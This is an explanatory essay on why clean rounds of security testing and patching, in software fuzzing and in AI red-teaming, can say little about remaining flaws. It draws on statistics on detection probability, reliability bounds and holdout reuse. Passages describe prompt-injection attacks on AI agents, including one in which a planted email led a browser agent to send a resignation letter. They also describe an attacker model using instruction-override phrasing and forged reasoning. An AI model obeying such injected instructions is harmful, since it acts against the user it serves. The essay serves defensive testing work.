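# When repeated rounds of finding and patching stop yielding real security evidence

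## What a round of finding and patching is, and the two ways it can come up clean

Developers of software, and increasingly of AI models, look for security weaknesses by attacking their own products. They usually work in rounds. An adversary searches for flaws, the developers patch what it finds, and the adversary tries again on the patched version. A flaw is a defect that an attacker could use, either in a program's code or in an AI model's safeguards. The adversary can be a person, a team, an automated tool or another AI model. Eventually a round finds no flaws, and people tend to treat this clean round as a sign that the product is safe to release.

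Often nobody knows how strongly a clean round indicates that software is secure. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) describes a meeting with a security company whose main product, a fuzzer, helped to certify medical devices. A fuzzer feeds a program many generated inputs and watches for crashes. The certification scheme set no minimum amount of fuzzing and no limit on the acceptable risk that a flaw remained. Each tester decided when to stop, and the company told Böhme that testers relied mostly on experience.

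### The loop, step by step

The steps are search, confirm, patch, retest, and search again. *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), an entry-level syllabus for professional testers from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), describes the middle steps. Someone reproduces the failure, then diagnoses and fixes the defect that caused it. A confirmation test then checks whether the fix worked, and regression tests check whether it broke something else.

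Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2PATCH*, automated the whole loop with two AI agents, working on known vulnerabilities in C/C++ and Java projects. One agent writes an exploit, and a separate controller runs it to see whether it works. The other agent edits the program until the exploit fails. The first agent then attacks the patched program, looking for a different route to the same weakness. The final patch must block every working exploit found along the way. Neither agent certifies its own success. The search has a fixed limit on effort, or budget, and Iranmanesh and colleagues take an exhausted budget to mean only that this particular search failed to find another way in.

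A code audit is limited by people's time. In December 2023 three consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits spent six engineer-weeks on part of curl, an open-source tool and library for transferring data that runs on phones, cars and servers. They read the code for HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's transfer protocol, and ran tools on it. Franco, López and Michaels (2024), in *cURL HTTP/3 Components Security Assessment*, grade each finding by severity, which is roughly how much harm it could do. "High" means a flaw that could affect many users and have serious reputational, legal or financial consequences; "informational" means no immediate risk. They also warn that audits have fixed time limits and that readers should not treat the findings as a complete list. The client then patches the code, and the auditors may return to check the repairs. curl's published list of audits includes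 one such "fix review", from 2022.

When a project publishes a flaw, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) project usually assigns it an identifier so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. For instance, curl's *QUIC zero-length UDP datagrams busy-loop* (2026) is the advisory for CVE-2026-11352, a flaw that let a malicious server stall a curl client indefinitely by continuously sending it empty packets.

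In a fuzzing campaign, a program called a fuzzer does the searching instead of consultants. It makes small changes to sample inputs, runs the target program on them, and keeps those that reach new code to alter again. It needs a harness, a small piece of code that passes each input to the program in a form the program accepts. A crash, or an alarm from a sanitizer (a checker that watches for errors such as writing past the end of a buffer), points to a possible flaw. The developers rerun the input to confirm the flaw, patch the program, and run the input again to check the patch. Google's OSS-Fuzz service fuzzes open-source projects daily. By May 2025 it had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs in about 1,000 projects, according to *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2025). Fuzzing like this is effectively continuous,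 so anyone who calls a round clean must first specify which build the round covers and how many hours it lasts.

Red-teaming an AI model follows the same order. The attacker tries to make the model do something its developer has ruled out, such as giving dangerous instructions or obeying a prompt injection, a command hidden in a web page or email the model will read. In OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the attacker is a language model, and its target is an AI agent that operates a web browser. The attacker drafts an injection, a simulator returns a trace of how the agent would react, and the attacker revises the draft several times before committing to it. One successful attack planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

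To patch the agent, OpenAI trained it further, giving priority to attacks that still worked. It also used what the attacks revealed to improve the monitoring, instructions and system safeguards around the model. A common patch outside the model is a filter that blocks suspicious inputs or outputs. Further training is unlike a software patch because nobody can point to the line of code that fixed the flaw. It changes how the model responds to a wide range of inputs, so a retest tends to give an attack success rate, while retesting a code fix would give a yes or no.

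### Few flaws left, or the wrong adversary

Suppose the round is clean. Either few flaws remain, or the flaws that remain are ones this adversary cannot find.

Detection probability is the chance that a given adversary finds a given flaw in one round. The same flaw may be almost certain to turn up in a code review and have no chance of turning up in a fuzzing campaign. When Trail of Bits began its audit, OSS-Fuzz was building curl without HTTP/3 support, so its probability of detecting any flaw in the HTTP/3 code was zero, however many machines Google added. The consultants wrote a harness for that code and ran it for several days without a failure. But the fuzzer had reached only 30% of the lines in curl's own module for QUIC, the transport protocol underneath HTTP/3, and none of the code in nghttp3, an outside library that curl relies on. Franco and colleagues suspected that encryption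 was blocking the fuzzer.

After reaching the code, the adversary must also recognise what it has triggered. Böhme's example is privilege escalation, in which an attacker gains rights they should not have. Without a checker for that kind of flaw, a fuzzer can trigger one and continue without detecting it.

The record of findings cannot show whether a program is nearly free of flaws or still has flaws that the adversary cannot find. In an invented example, one program has 50 flaws, and the adversary has a one-half chance of finding each remaining flaw in each round. Another program has the same 50 flaws and ten more that this adversary cannot find. If every patch works, both programs yield about 25 findings in the first round, 12 or 13 in the second, six in the third, and most likely none by the eighth. By then the first program is nearly free of flaws, but the second still has ten.

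A round can also miss a flaw by chance. If the adversary has a one-half probability of detecting a flaw in each round, another round by the same adversary is a sensible way to catch it. Repeating the round won't catch the other ten flaws, however many times the team does it.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported a nearly clean round of finding and patching. It had built an attacking model called GPT-Red, used GPT-Red's attacks to train its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and then tested the new model against GPT-Red. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the new model failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the user's own messages. That figure could mean that GPT-5.6 Sol resists such injections in general, or only the kinds that GPT-Red tends to write. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, the technical paper behind the announcement, acknowledge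 that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red missed. OpenAI also tested the model on attacks and task domains that it had kept out of training, and those tests bear more directly on whether the model's resistance is general.

### The pesticide paradox

Software testers have known about this for decades. Beizer (1990) named it the pesticide paradox in *Software Testing Techniques*, writing that every method of preventing or finding bugs leaves "a residue of subtler bugs against which those methods are ineffectual". Similarly, a farmer who sprays the same field with the same chemical every year ends up with the insects that tolerate it. The ten leftover flaws in the invented program are such a residue.

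Beizer added a corollary, that test suites wear out, and gave a different mechanism for it. Programmers who get feedback on their bugs change their habits to avoid the bugs they know about. The suite then catches less, and the better the feedback, the faster it wears out. So over repeated rounds, patching removes the flaws that the adversary is good at finding, and the defenders learn what the adversary looks for. Training an AI model on an adversary's successful attacks produces the second effect deliberately and quickly.

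ISTQB still teaches Beizer's law under the heading "Tests wear out" and recommends changing old tests and writing new ones. It makes an exception for regression testing, which repeats the same tests on purpose. The law is a practitioner's maxim, though, and a team has to measure how quickly a particular adversary stops finding new flaws.

An adversary that keeps learning may keep finding new attacks for longer. Wallace and colleagues trained attacker and defender models together. The attacker's success rate dipped each time a defender learned to resist a strategy, and the attacker then moved on to another. Early in training it used crude orders to ignore previous instructions, and later it forged passages that imitated the defender's own reasoning. In preliminary runs against a single defender, however, the attacker often settled into a narrow class of attacks, and the researchers had to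 use many different defenders to keep its attacks varied.

### False silence

Two mundane causes can also produce a clean round, regardless of how many flaws remain or how clever the adversary is.

A round can come up clean because the harness is broken. At the end of November 2022, OSS-Fuzz was reaching over 50% of curl's lines. On 1 December it reached 6.62%. Franco and colleagues traced the drop to an upgrade of OpenSSL, an encryption library. The new version installed a file in a directory named "lib64", but the fuzzing scripts looked in "lib", so they built curl without encryption support. The harnesses needed that support and could no longer reach most of the code. The fuzzing jobs kept running, and nobody noticed the problem for over a year.

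The harm seems to have been small. After the coverage was restored, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *curl HTTP/3 security audit* (2024) that there had been no explosion in issues. He took this as confirmation that the project had not slipped while coverage was reduced. That is reasonable for flaws the repaired fuzzer can reach. The year without crash reports adds no further evidence, because the fuzzer could not have detected new flaws in the code it no longer ran, however many there were.

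Curl's collapse was extreme, but smaller ones are not rare. Görz and colleagues followed 342 OSS-Fuzz projects and found that coverage held up well on average, even where nobody maintained the harness. But about 5% of fuzz targets lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update. The average leaves out harnesses that broke completely, and 18% of daily coverage reports were missing, mostly because of broken builds.

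When Iranmanesh and colleagues run an exploit against a patched program, they record the result as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. A timeout, a failed build or a missing harness counts as inconclusive. Without that third category, a test that never ran would be mistaken for a patch that worked.

The other mundane cause is a change in the rule for what counts as a flaw. In each round of *ReSI* (2026), a scheme for repeated red-teaming and retraining of AI models, a set of attack methods uses a pool of risky requests to attack the current model, producing pairs of inputs *x* and responses *y*. The round keeps the pairs for which Unsafe(*x*, *y*) = 1. The number of pairs kept can fall because the model improved, but it can also fall without any gain in security if the attack methods got weaker, the pool of requests changed, or the Unsafe test became more lenient.

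The number of findings can vary just as much when people decide what qualifies. In May 2026 Stenberg received a scan of curl by Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic, that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* reports that curl's security team judged three to be false positives, one to be an ordinary bug, and one to be a low-severity vulnerability. So the same scan yields five findings or one, and a team that counts only medium severity and above could call the round clean. Any of these rules is defensible if the team applies it in every round, but a team that tightens its rule between rounds will record progress it hasn't made.

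For AI models, another model often applies the rule. In *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a judge model scores each response from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly harmful), and only a 0 counts as safe. Counting 1s as safe too could raise the reported safety rate without any change to the model under test. Graders also make mistakes. In one set of attacks written by people, the grader recorded a single success against GPT-5.6, but Wallace and colleagues inspected it and found that the model had in fact resisted. Such corrections are legitimate, but they bias the results in the defender's favor unless someone also rereads a sample of the attacks that the grader marked as failures.

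### What the people running the rounds have to decide

Before the first search, the team must choose which attacks to hold back for testing and keep them away from the people or training runs that produce the patches, because developers cannot forget a test they have already patched against. Each patch then needs a check that goes further than replaying the attack that prompted it, since blocking one input is easier than fixing the underlying flaw. As the team finds fewer flaws, it must also estimate how many remain, which the number found so far does not show.

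At some point, the money for another round would be better spent on a new adversary whose methods, knowledge or tools differ enough to find what the present one misses. The usual reason, given by ISTQB, is that independent testers tend to recognise different kinds of failure because their background and biases differ from the developers'. ISTQB adds that independence does not replace familiarity, and that developers can find many defects in their own code efficiently. Newcomers have blind spots too. In the curl report, the Trail of Bits consultants said they knew the HTTP/3 specification less well than curl's developers did, which limited their ability to spot where the code departed from it.

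## How much a clean round should change the estimate of what is left

In the invented example above, the adversary had no chance of finding the ten leftover flaws. In practice, the adversary could often find the leftover flaws, but only with luck or a great many rounds. With a few assumptions, a team can calculate how many such flaws patching leaves behind and how much one more clean round should change its estimate, which is often very little.

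### What patching leaves behind

Let p be the probability that an adversary finds a particular flaw in one round. The flaw survives one round with probability 1 − p and, if the rounds are independent, survives k rounds with probability (1 − p)^k.

Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* applies the same formula to fuzzing, with each generated input in place of a round. It assumes that the product, the fuzzer and the definition of a bug all stay the same, and that the chance of finding one bug hardly depends on which others the fuzzer has already found. Patching changes the product, but the formula still holds if each patch removes the flaw it targets and leaves the others exactly as hard to find as before.

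Now suppose a program has 30 flaws, 20 of them easy for this adversary (p = 0.5) and ten hard (p = 0.01). If every patch works, the expected numbers are as follows.

| Rounds completed | Easy flaws left | Hard flaws left | Findings expected in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 10.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 9.9 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 9.7 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 9.5 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 9.0 | 0.1 |

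After five rounds the team has patched about 20 flaws, and the sixth round has roughly a two-in-three chance of being clean. But almost all the hard flaws remain. They made up a third of the flaws at the start and now make up about 94% of those left. At this rate the same adversary would need 69 rounds to halve their number.

Nobody knows p in advance, but people have measured it for known flaws. Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, took a flaw he had found by hand in the Linux kernel's file-sharing server and gave the relevant 3,300 lines of code to OpenAI's o3 model 100 times. The model found the flaw in eight runs. In 66 runs it concluded that the code had no bug, so a team whose only run was one of those would have recorded a clean round. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in three runs out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. When Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines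 instead, it found the flaw in only one run out of 100. These models are long out of date, but the experiment shows that p can also depend on how much code the adversary has to read.

If p varies a lot between flaws, repeating a search finds far fewer new flaws than the average success rate suggests. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the security patches for 100 known Linux kernel flaws and had it write programs to trigger them. The agent triggered 56 on the first pass. If every flaw had been equally hard, a second pass would have triggered about 25 of the remaining 44. Pu and colleagues kept rerunning the failures until a pass added nothing, and the total reached only 64. That last pass was clean even though 36 known flaws remained and the agent had each one's patch to show it where to look.

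Attacks on AI models' safeguards vary in difficulty in the same way. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed data from repeated attempts to get models to comply with 159 harmful requests. For any one request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all the requests, it usually shrinks far more slowly, because a few requests have a tiny chance of success on each attempt. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the slow average decline requires a tail of such requests. For instance, if the chances of success are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, doubling the number of attempts only halves the share of requests that have not yet succeeded.

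### What one more clean round is worth

Bayes' rule determines how far evidence should shift an opinion. It multiplies the odds of one hypothesis against another by the ratio of the evidence's probability under the first to its probability under the second.

Suppose the team has finished with the easy flaws and is deciding whether ten hard flaws remain or none do. If none remain, the next round will be clean. If ten remain, the same adversary misses all of them with probability 0.99^10, or about 0.90. A clean round therefore multiplies the odds that none remain by 1/0.90, or about 1.1. If the team thought the two possibilities equally likely before the round, it should lower its probability that ten remain from 50% to 47.5%.

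Suppose the team instead hires a fresh adversary that finds each of these flaws with probability 0.3. If all ten remain, it misses every one with probability 0.7^10, or 0.028. A clean round from this adversary therefore cuts the odds that they remain by a factor of about 35, and the probability falls from 50% to under 3%. The original adversary would need about 35 clean rounds in a row for the same effect.

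This result depends on the newcomer's 0.3 chance of finding each flaw. If that chance were also 0.01, a clean round would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.1, whatever the newcomer's fee, and adversaries often miss the same flaws for the same reasons. The result also depends on how many flaws might remain. If the alternative to "none remain" is one flaw instead of ten, the newcomer has a 0.7 chance of missing it, and the factor drops to 1.4. A single clean round by a fresh adversary can therefore be good evidence that there aren't many flaws left, but it is poor evidence that there isn't one, and one may be all an attacker needs.

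Some evidence suggests that changing the adversary changes p. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran AI models in 24 configurations, twice each, to look for vulnerabilities. The runs found 265 confirmed security flaws, counted by root cause. The best configuration found 160 of them in its two runs, and the others found the 105 that it missed both times. Thirty-eight flaws were each found by only one model. Repetition also helped, since an average run found between 68% and 91% of what the same model found in two. However, the total of 265 does not include flaws that every model missed.

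### No failures in n trials

The Bayesian calculation needs a value of p for flaws that nobody has seen. The rule of three, a shortcut from medical statistics, doesn't need one because it estimates only how often something might still go wrong after n trials without a failure.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained the rule to surgeons who were reporting operations without complications. If each trial carries a risk r, the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − r)^n. The upper bound is the value of r that makes this chance 5%, since any higher risk would make n passes even less likely. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small r the logarithm of 1 − r is about −r, so the bound is about 3/n. The approximation is good for n above about 30.

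Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. By the same rule, Claude Sonnet 3.5's zero finds in 100 runs of Heelan's test are compatible with a detection probability of up to 3%, the rate he observed for Sonnet 3.7.

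For a security team, the result depends on what it counts as a trial. If a trial is one attack attempt, 3,000 failed attempts put an upper bound of 0.1% on the success rate per attempt. If a trial is a whole round, the exact upper bound on the chance that the next round finds something is 95% after one clean round and 45% after five. Trials from before the last patch don't count unless the team is sure the patch introduced nothing new.

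A low success rate per attempt may also offer little protection, because an attacker needs only one success and can often try many times. At a true rate of 0.1%, an attacker who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. The bound is the highest rate at which the team still had a 5% chance of seeing no successes, so an attacker who makes the same number of attempts at that rate has a 95% chance of at least one.

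The rule also requires future use to resemble the trials, which is reasonable for surgery if the next patients are like the previous ones. Bishop and Povyakalo's *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* extends this kind of calculation to protection systems whose real demands come in different proportions from the tests. But an attacker looks for inputs that the testers didn't try, and can change the proportions at will. The 3/n bound applies only to more attempts of the sort the team has already made. For a fuzzer, Böhme recommends Good–Turing estimation, which uses the number of behaviours seen exactly once to estimate the chance of meeting a new one, but it too applies only to inputs from that fuzzer.

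A Bayesian estimate can include information from elsewhere, such as how earlier products fared, but when a round finds no failures, the estimate depends heavily on the prior belief. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that even priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions here, and that a deliberately cautious figure can backfire when used in a later decision. A team is better off writing down what it believed before the round, and why.

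### The limits of testing for very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an extreme case of this problem. Regulators required civil aircraft systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours, and the paper examined whether testing could ever show that software met such a standard.

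If an observer initially treats every possible failure rate as equally plausible, then after t₀ hours without a failure, the observer's probability that the program will survive another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so a thousand hours without a failure justify even odds on another thousand. Even odds on a billion hours would require a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years.

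An observer with more faith in the developers could reach the same confidence after less testing, but only by starting with most of it. Littlewood and Strigini considered someone who sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million. In one of their examples, that person must already have put the chance at 46% before the test, so the test raised it by only four points.

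Testing also had diminishing returns when developers fixed each flaw as it appeared. Littlewood and Strigini examined failure data from one such project, a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Flaws that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later flaws take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the flaws caused an error only about once in every 5,000 years of execution.

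A good record on earlier projects provides only limited reassurance about the next one. If a method has succeeded on all of n previous products and the observer began with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore leave a one-in-twelve chance of failure, and even that assumes the new product is like the old ones.

Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need such extreme reliability. They cited British nuclear guidelines that never allowed a safety assessment to assume safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so any further reduction in risk had to come from separate protection.

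Littlewood and Strigini revisited the argument eighteen years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They accept that cheaper computing makes far longer simulated tests feasible. But as the number of tests grows, other doubts become more important, such as whether the test harness works and whether the oracle, the check that separates right outputs from wrong ones, can be trusted. (For example, curl's fuzzing jobs ran for a year without reaching most of the code.) They also object to readers who credit them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They argue that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and that it moves as technology changes.

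That work was about accidental failures. Security is harder in one respect, because a flaw that ordinary use would trigger once in 5,000 years can be quick to exploit for someone who has read the code and knows which input to send.

### A worst case that falls as testing continues

The calculations for failure-free running ignore the flaws that the team found and fixed along the way. *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) uses the repair history to bound the remaining failure rate. The bound depends only on the initial number of flaws, N, and the time spent in testing or use, t.

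Suppose one flaw causes failures at a rate of λ per hour. It survives t hours without showing itself with probability e^(−λt). It can only cause trouble later if it survives, so its expected contribution to the future failure rate is λe^(−λt). A flaw with a high rate has almost certainly gone by then, and one with a very low rate hardly matters. After 1,000 hours, the contributions of three different flaws would be:

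- λ = 0.1 per hour: practically zero, because the team has almost certainly found it.
- λ = 0.001 per hour: 0.00037 per hour.
- λ = 0.00001 per hour: 0.00001 per hour, almost unchanged by the testing.

The flaw that contributes most has a rate between these extremes. The derivative of λe^(−λt) with respect to λ is (1 − λt)e^(−λt), which is zero when λ = 1/t. At that rate the contribution is 1/(e·t), where e is about 2.718. No flaw can contribute more than this on average, whatever its true rate, so N flaws together contribute at most N/(e·t).

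With ten flaws and 1,000 hours, the bound is 0.0037 failures per hour, or one every 272 hours. Ten times as much testing lowers it to one every 2,720 hours. The bound keeps falling without any estimate of detection probabilities, which is a good reason to keep testing. But it limits the failure rate, not the number of flaws, so all ten could still be present if each causes failures rarely enough.

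Bishop and Bloomfield assume that each flaw has a constant failure rate, that removing one flaw does not affect the others, and that developers fix a flaw as soon as it causes a failure. They then relax some of these assumptions. If developers need d failures to diagnose each flaw, the bound becomes d times larger. A bad patch that introduces a new flaw matters less over time, because continued use tests the new flaw too. A change in how people use the program is more serious in the short run. If they move into an area that nobody has used before, that area has had effectively no testing time, and the failure rate can jump.

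Their data fit the bound reasonably well. In an experiment with three versions of one program, which had a total of 31 known flaws, most of the observed times to failure were longer than the predicted minimum, and the one that fell far short came from a faulty correction. Field data from telephone switches also broadly followed the bound. Some results after long use were poor, and Bishop and Bloomfield link these to new installations with different configurations. But these tests were made after the fact. For the switches, they set N at one and a half times the number of known flaws, and a team in the middle of its rounds doesn't yet have the final count.

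The bound can also be too pessimistic, because real flaws rarely all have the worst possible failure rate. If their rates are spread over five orders of magnitude in a particular regular way, the true failure rate is about a quarter of the bound. Bishop and Bloomfield later derived a less pessimistic figure in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, based on evidence that failure rates tend to follow a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

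### Why debugged systems fail under new conditions

Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) independently reached a similar result in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, where they set out to explain why large systems improve so slowly with testing. A single flaw's chance of surviving falls exponentially with testing. But measurements on large systems, beginning with IBM's mainframe operating systems, showed the failure rate falling only as k/t, where k is a constant and t is the amount of testing, so doubling the testing only halves the failure rate.

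The explanation is again a mixture of easy and hard flaws. Suppose that every tenfold band of failure rates holds about the same number of flaws. For example, about as many flaws appear once in 100 to 1,000 hours as once in 1,000 to 10,000. The density of flaws with rate λ is then k/λ. Multiplying this by each flaw's expected contribution to the failure rate after t hours of testing, λe^(−λt), and adding up over all rates gives k/t. The failures at that point come mostly from flaws with rates near 1/t, so they come from rarer flaws as testing continues.

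Brady and colleagues also give a formal argument, borrowed from thermodynamics, that debugging removes the smallest number of flaws consistent with passing the tests. If developers patch only what failed, every flaw that the tests didn't trigger remains. A developer who sees one flaw and fixes all the related ones removes more than this minimum. Brady and colleagues compare the process to natural selection, which removes only the defects that matter in the present environment and leaves others that may be exposed when the environment changes.

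The effect can be large for rarely used code. A component that runs in one test out of 1,000 has had a thousandth of the testing of one that runs in every test, so it fails about 1,000 times more often when it does run. In ordinary use, it runs so rarely that it adds no more to the overall failure rate than a frequently used one. But an attacker who can make the program run that component every time will find it 1,000 times less reliable than the testers' figures suggest.

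Brady and colleagues report seeing the pattern the theory predicts in their own experience of software development. A debugging team improves a program quickly and then reaches diminishing returns. When another tester takes over the "tested" program, they often find several important bugs quite soon. Brady and colleagues conclude that the failure time a tester measures gives virtually no further information about how the program will perform for a customer who uses it differently. They also suggest that test stages run by different people would be more efficient in parallel than in series, because each tester would then find bugs more often. Their evidence for the handover effect is anecdotal, but the results from AI scanners are consistent with it, since a single configuration missed much of what the others found.

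### When silence is strong evidence

Clean rounds still have some value. The pessimistic results depend on a tail of flaws that the adversary is very unlikely to find, and some systems may have no such tail.

If ten flaws remain and the adversary has an even chance of finding each one in a round, the probability of a clean round is 0.5^10, or about one in 1,000. A clean round therefore raises the odds that none remain, relative to ten remaining, by a factor of about 1,000. A single flaw with the same chance of being found has a 3% chance of surviving five rounds. When detection probabilities are similar across flaws and not too small, a few clean rounds by the same adversary are enough to conclude that no flaws remain, and hiring somebody new adds little.

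Bishop and Bloomfield's model shows the same thing. Only a program whose flaws all share one failure rate, λ, can reach their worst-case bound, and only when the testing time t equals 1/λ. After that, the program's failure rate falls quickly. If ten flaws each cause a failure once in 100 hours, the expected failure rate after 1,000 hours of testing and repair is about 0.0000045 per hour, or about 1/800 of the bound. Brady and colleagues likewise expect small systems with only a few flaws to improve exponentially.

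Schaeffer and colleagues found an exception of this sort. Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct had no tail of very difficult requests. The attackers got it to comply with all 159 requests within the permitted number of attempts, which means that this attack method was a sensitive detector on that model. If the method had later failed on a patched version, the failure would have been informative, at least about those requests and that style of attack.

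A strong reason to expect few flaws also supports a low estimate of what is left. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* extends the N/(e·t) theory to programs that probably have no defects. If there is a 1% chance that any defect exists, the program has at least a 99% chance of never failing because of one, however long it runs. For a small, simple component with a good development history, a clean round may confirm what the team already had reason to believe.

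It is hard to know which situation one is in. Microsoft's post on fuzzing curves reports that a formula with a single detection probability fitted real data reasonably well, and that one with three fitted almost perfectly. The post attributes this to the easy bugs being already gone and the tough ones being mostly out of reach, so a good fit describes only the flaws that the fuzzer can find.

Repeat runs have the same limitation. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the security company Snyk had AI models scan the same code five times and compared the results with those of its own scanner. Of the 158 distinct reference findings that the models matched, 134 appeared in all five runs, so one clean scan would be strong evidence against flaws like those. The models also reported 161 findings that were not in the reference set. Half of these appeared in only one run, though some may be false alarms.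 Neither group includes flaws that the models missed every time. A team has to test its adversary on flaws that somebody else found or planted to learn whether the adversary finding no flaws means much.

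## Keeping back tests that the patches never see

Suppose a team has 1,000 attack prompts, and 200 of them get past an AI model's safeguards. The team adds the exact text of those 200 prompts to a blocklist and reruns all 1,000, and none get through. Another team starts with the same model and prompts but retrains the model until it resists that whole style of attack, and again none get through. Changing a few words in a prompt would defeat the first patch but not the second. Rerunning the old prompts won't reveal this difference, because both teams built their patches around them, but testing a few hundred new prompts of the same kind would.

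Those new prompts are useful only if nobody has patched against them, so the team has to set them aside before the first round. Even if the team never reads them and sees only its total score, it will keep the changes that raised the score and drop the ones that lowered it. Some of the changes it keeps will have raised the score by luck, so over many rounds the patches come to fit these particular prompts.

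### How quickly a reused test set wears out

Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) points out that the standard theory assumes the analyst chooses every question before seeing the data. In practice, each question usually depends on the answers to earlier ones.

Suppose the hidden set has n tests, chosen at random from a much larger population of attacks, and the team scores k versions of its product on them. The error is the largest gap between any version's score and its true rate over that population. If the team chose all k versions before seeing any scores, the error grows like √(ln k / n). For a single version, the chance of an error above ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n), and for k versions it is at most k times that bound. Because the bound falls exponentially as ε grows, a slightly larger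 ε makes up for a much larger k.

If each version depends on earlier scores, the error can grow like √(k/n). For n = 1,000 and k = 100, the two expressions give about 0.07 and 0.32. Both omit constant factors, so they compare how fast the errors grow but don't predict their size.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that produces the faster growth. The setting is a machine-learning competition in which entrants guess hidden labels and a public leaderboard shows their scores. The attacker submits many sets of random yes/no guesses, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each item. Each kept set is right slightly more than half the time on these items by luck, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 1,000 items and 1,000 random submissions, the best single submission would score about 55% and the vote about 71%, but the vote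 would score 50% on new items.

An honest analyst can make the same mistake. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation in which an analyst tries to predict a label from 10,000 variables, using 10,000 examples for training and 10,000 held back. The labels were random, so no method could average better than 50% on new data. The analyst kept only variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 that looked strongest in training. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the held-back examples. A security team makes much the same mistake if it checks each new filter rule against the hidden attacks, keeps the rules that help, and then reports the filter's score on those attacks.

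### Giving away less with each answer

The remedy is to limit what the team learns each time it uses the hidden tests. If all the results so far fit into b bits, there are at most 2^b possible sequences of results. For any one sequence, the team's next version is the same whichever tests are in the hidden set, so the ordinary statistics apply. Allowing for every sequence multiplies the chance of a misleading score by at most 2^b, which a moderately larger test set can offset.

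Dwork and colleagues built a "reusable holdout", called Thresholdout, using a related idea from data privacy. The analyst submits a question, and the algorithm compares the answer on the training data with the answer on the held-back data. If the two are close, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-back answer with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The analyst can ask an enormous number of questions as long as few of them expose overfitting. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy.

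Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. In a trial with 4,000 hidden labels, the majority-vote attack badly distorted an ordinary leaderboard but barely affected the Ladder. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a contest on the competition website Kaggle, and the Ladder ranked them nearly the same as the ordinary leaderboard did.

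Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reduced the answer to a single bit that shows whether the new version beats the best so far. With 5,000 tests, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the guaranteed margin of error is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. The AI agents doing the research found models at least as good with the single bit as with full scores.

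Like the rule of three, these guarantees assume that the tests are a random sample of the cases the product will meet later, but an attacker doesn't supply a random sample. Keeping the tests secret stops the score from being inflated, but it doesn't broaden what they cover. If every hidden test is a prompt injection in an email, the results support conclusions only about injections in emails, and an attacker can put one in a calendar invitation.

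### Why popular image tests survived years of reuse

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) concluded that tuning image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 test error had not led to overfitting. Researchers had spent almost a decade tuning classifiers against the same public test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the theory suggests that this should have made these tests, the best known in machine learning, useless long ago. Recht and colleagues built new test sets by following the original procedures closely and ran existing models on them.

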